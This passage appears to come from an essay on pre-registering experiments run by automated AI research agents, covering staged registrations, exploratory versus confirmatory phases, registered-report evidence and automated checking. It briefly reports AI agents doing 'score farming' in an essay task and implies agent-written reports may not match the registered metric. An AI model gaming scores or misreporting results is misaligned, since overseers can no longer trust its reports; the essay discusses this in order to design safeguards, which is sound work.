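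A plan can allow for some faults in the test. Vaccaro describes staged registrations, which fix in advance how the design will change after a pilot. For example, researchers might plan to switch to harder questions if accuracy in the pilot exceeds 90%. Arcadia's backdoor test was far too easy, and a rule like this would have required stronger attacks without relying on the agents to think of them.

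Researchers can still follow up surprises under pre-registration, because the plan only has to cover the test at the end rather than the whole project. In the exploratory phase, an agent can change metrics, drop ideas and pursue anything odd it finds, as long as it logs the work and presents the results as hypotheses. The confirmatory phase then tests one or a few of these hypotheses on new data. Most of the 100 experiments that an autoresearch loop runs in a night need no registration, because nobody will act on them individually.

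Registered reports don't seem to make research duller, either. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and no lower for novelty or creativity. The study covered only published papers, so it can't show whether the format discouraged anyone from trying a riskier idea.

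In clinical trials, researchers often depart from their plans, and checking is slow; Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial. An automated pipeline has an advantage if the registration is precise enough for a program to apply, because the program can calculate the registered metric and put the result at the top of the report, whatever the agent writes underneath. Private registrations need a different safeguard. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that another, OSF, eventually makes every registration public.

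A registration can also do harm if it fixes the conclusion instead of the test. Arcadia thinks that fixing the conclusion may have encouraged the score farming in its essay task. This risk is easy to avoid by wording the question neutrally and stating what will happen after each possible answer. Under the registration above, an agent that reports "stay with 5 passages" has completed its task as fully as one that reports an improvement.
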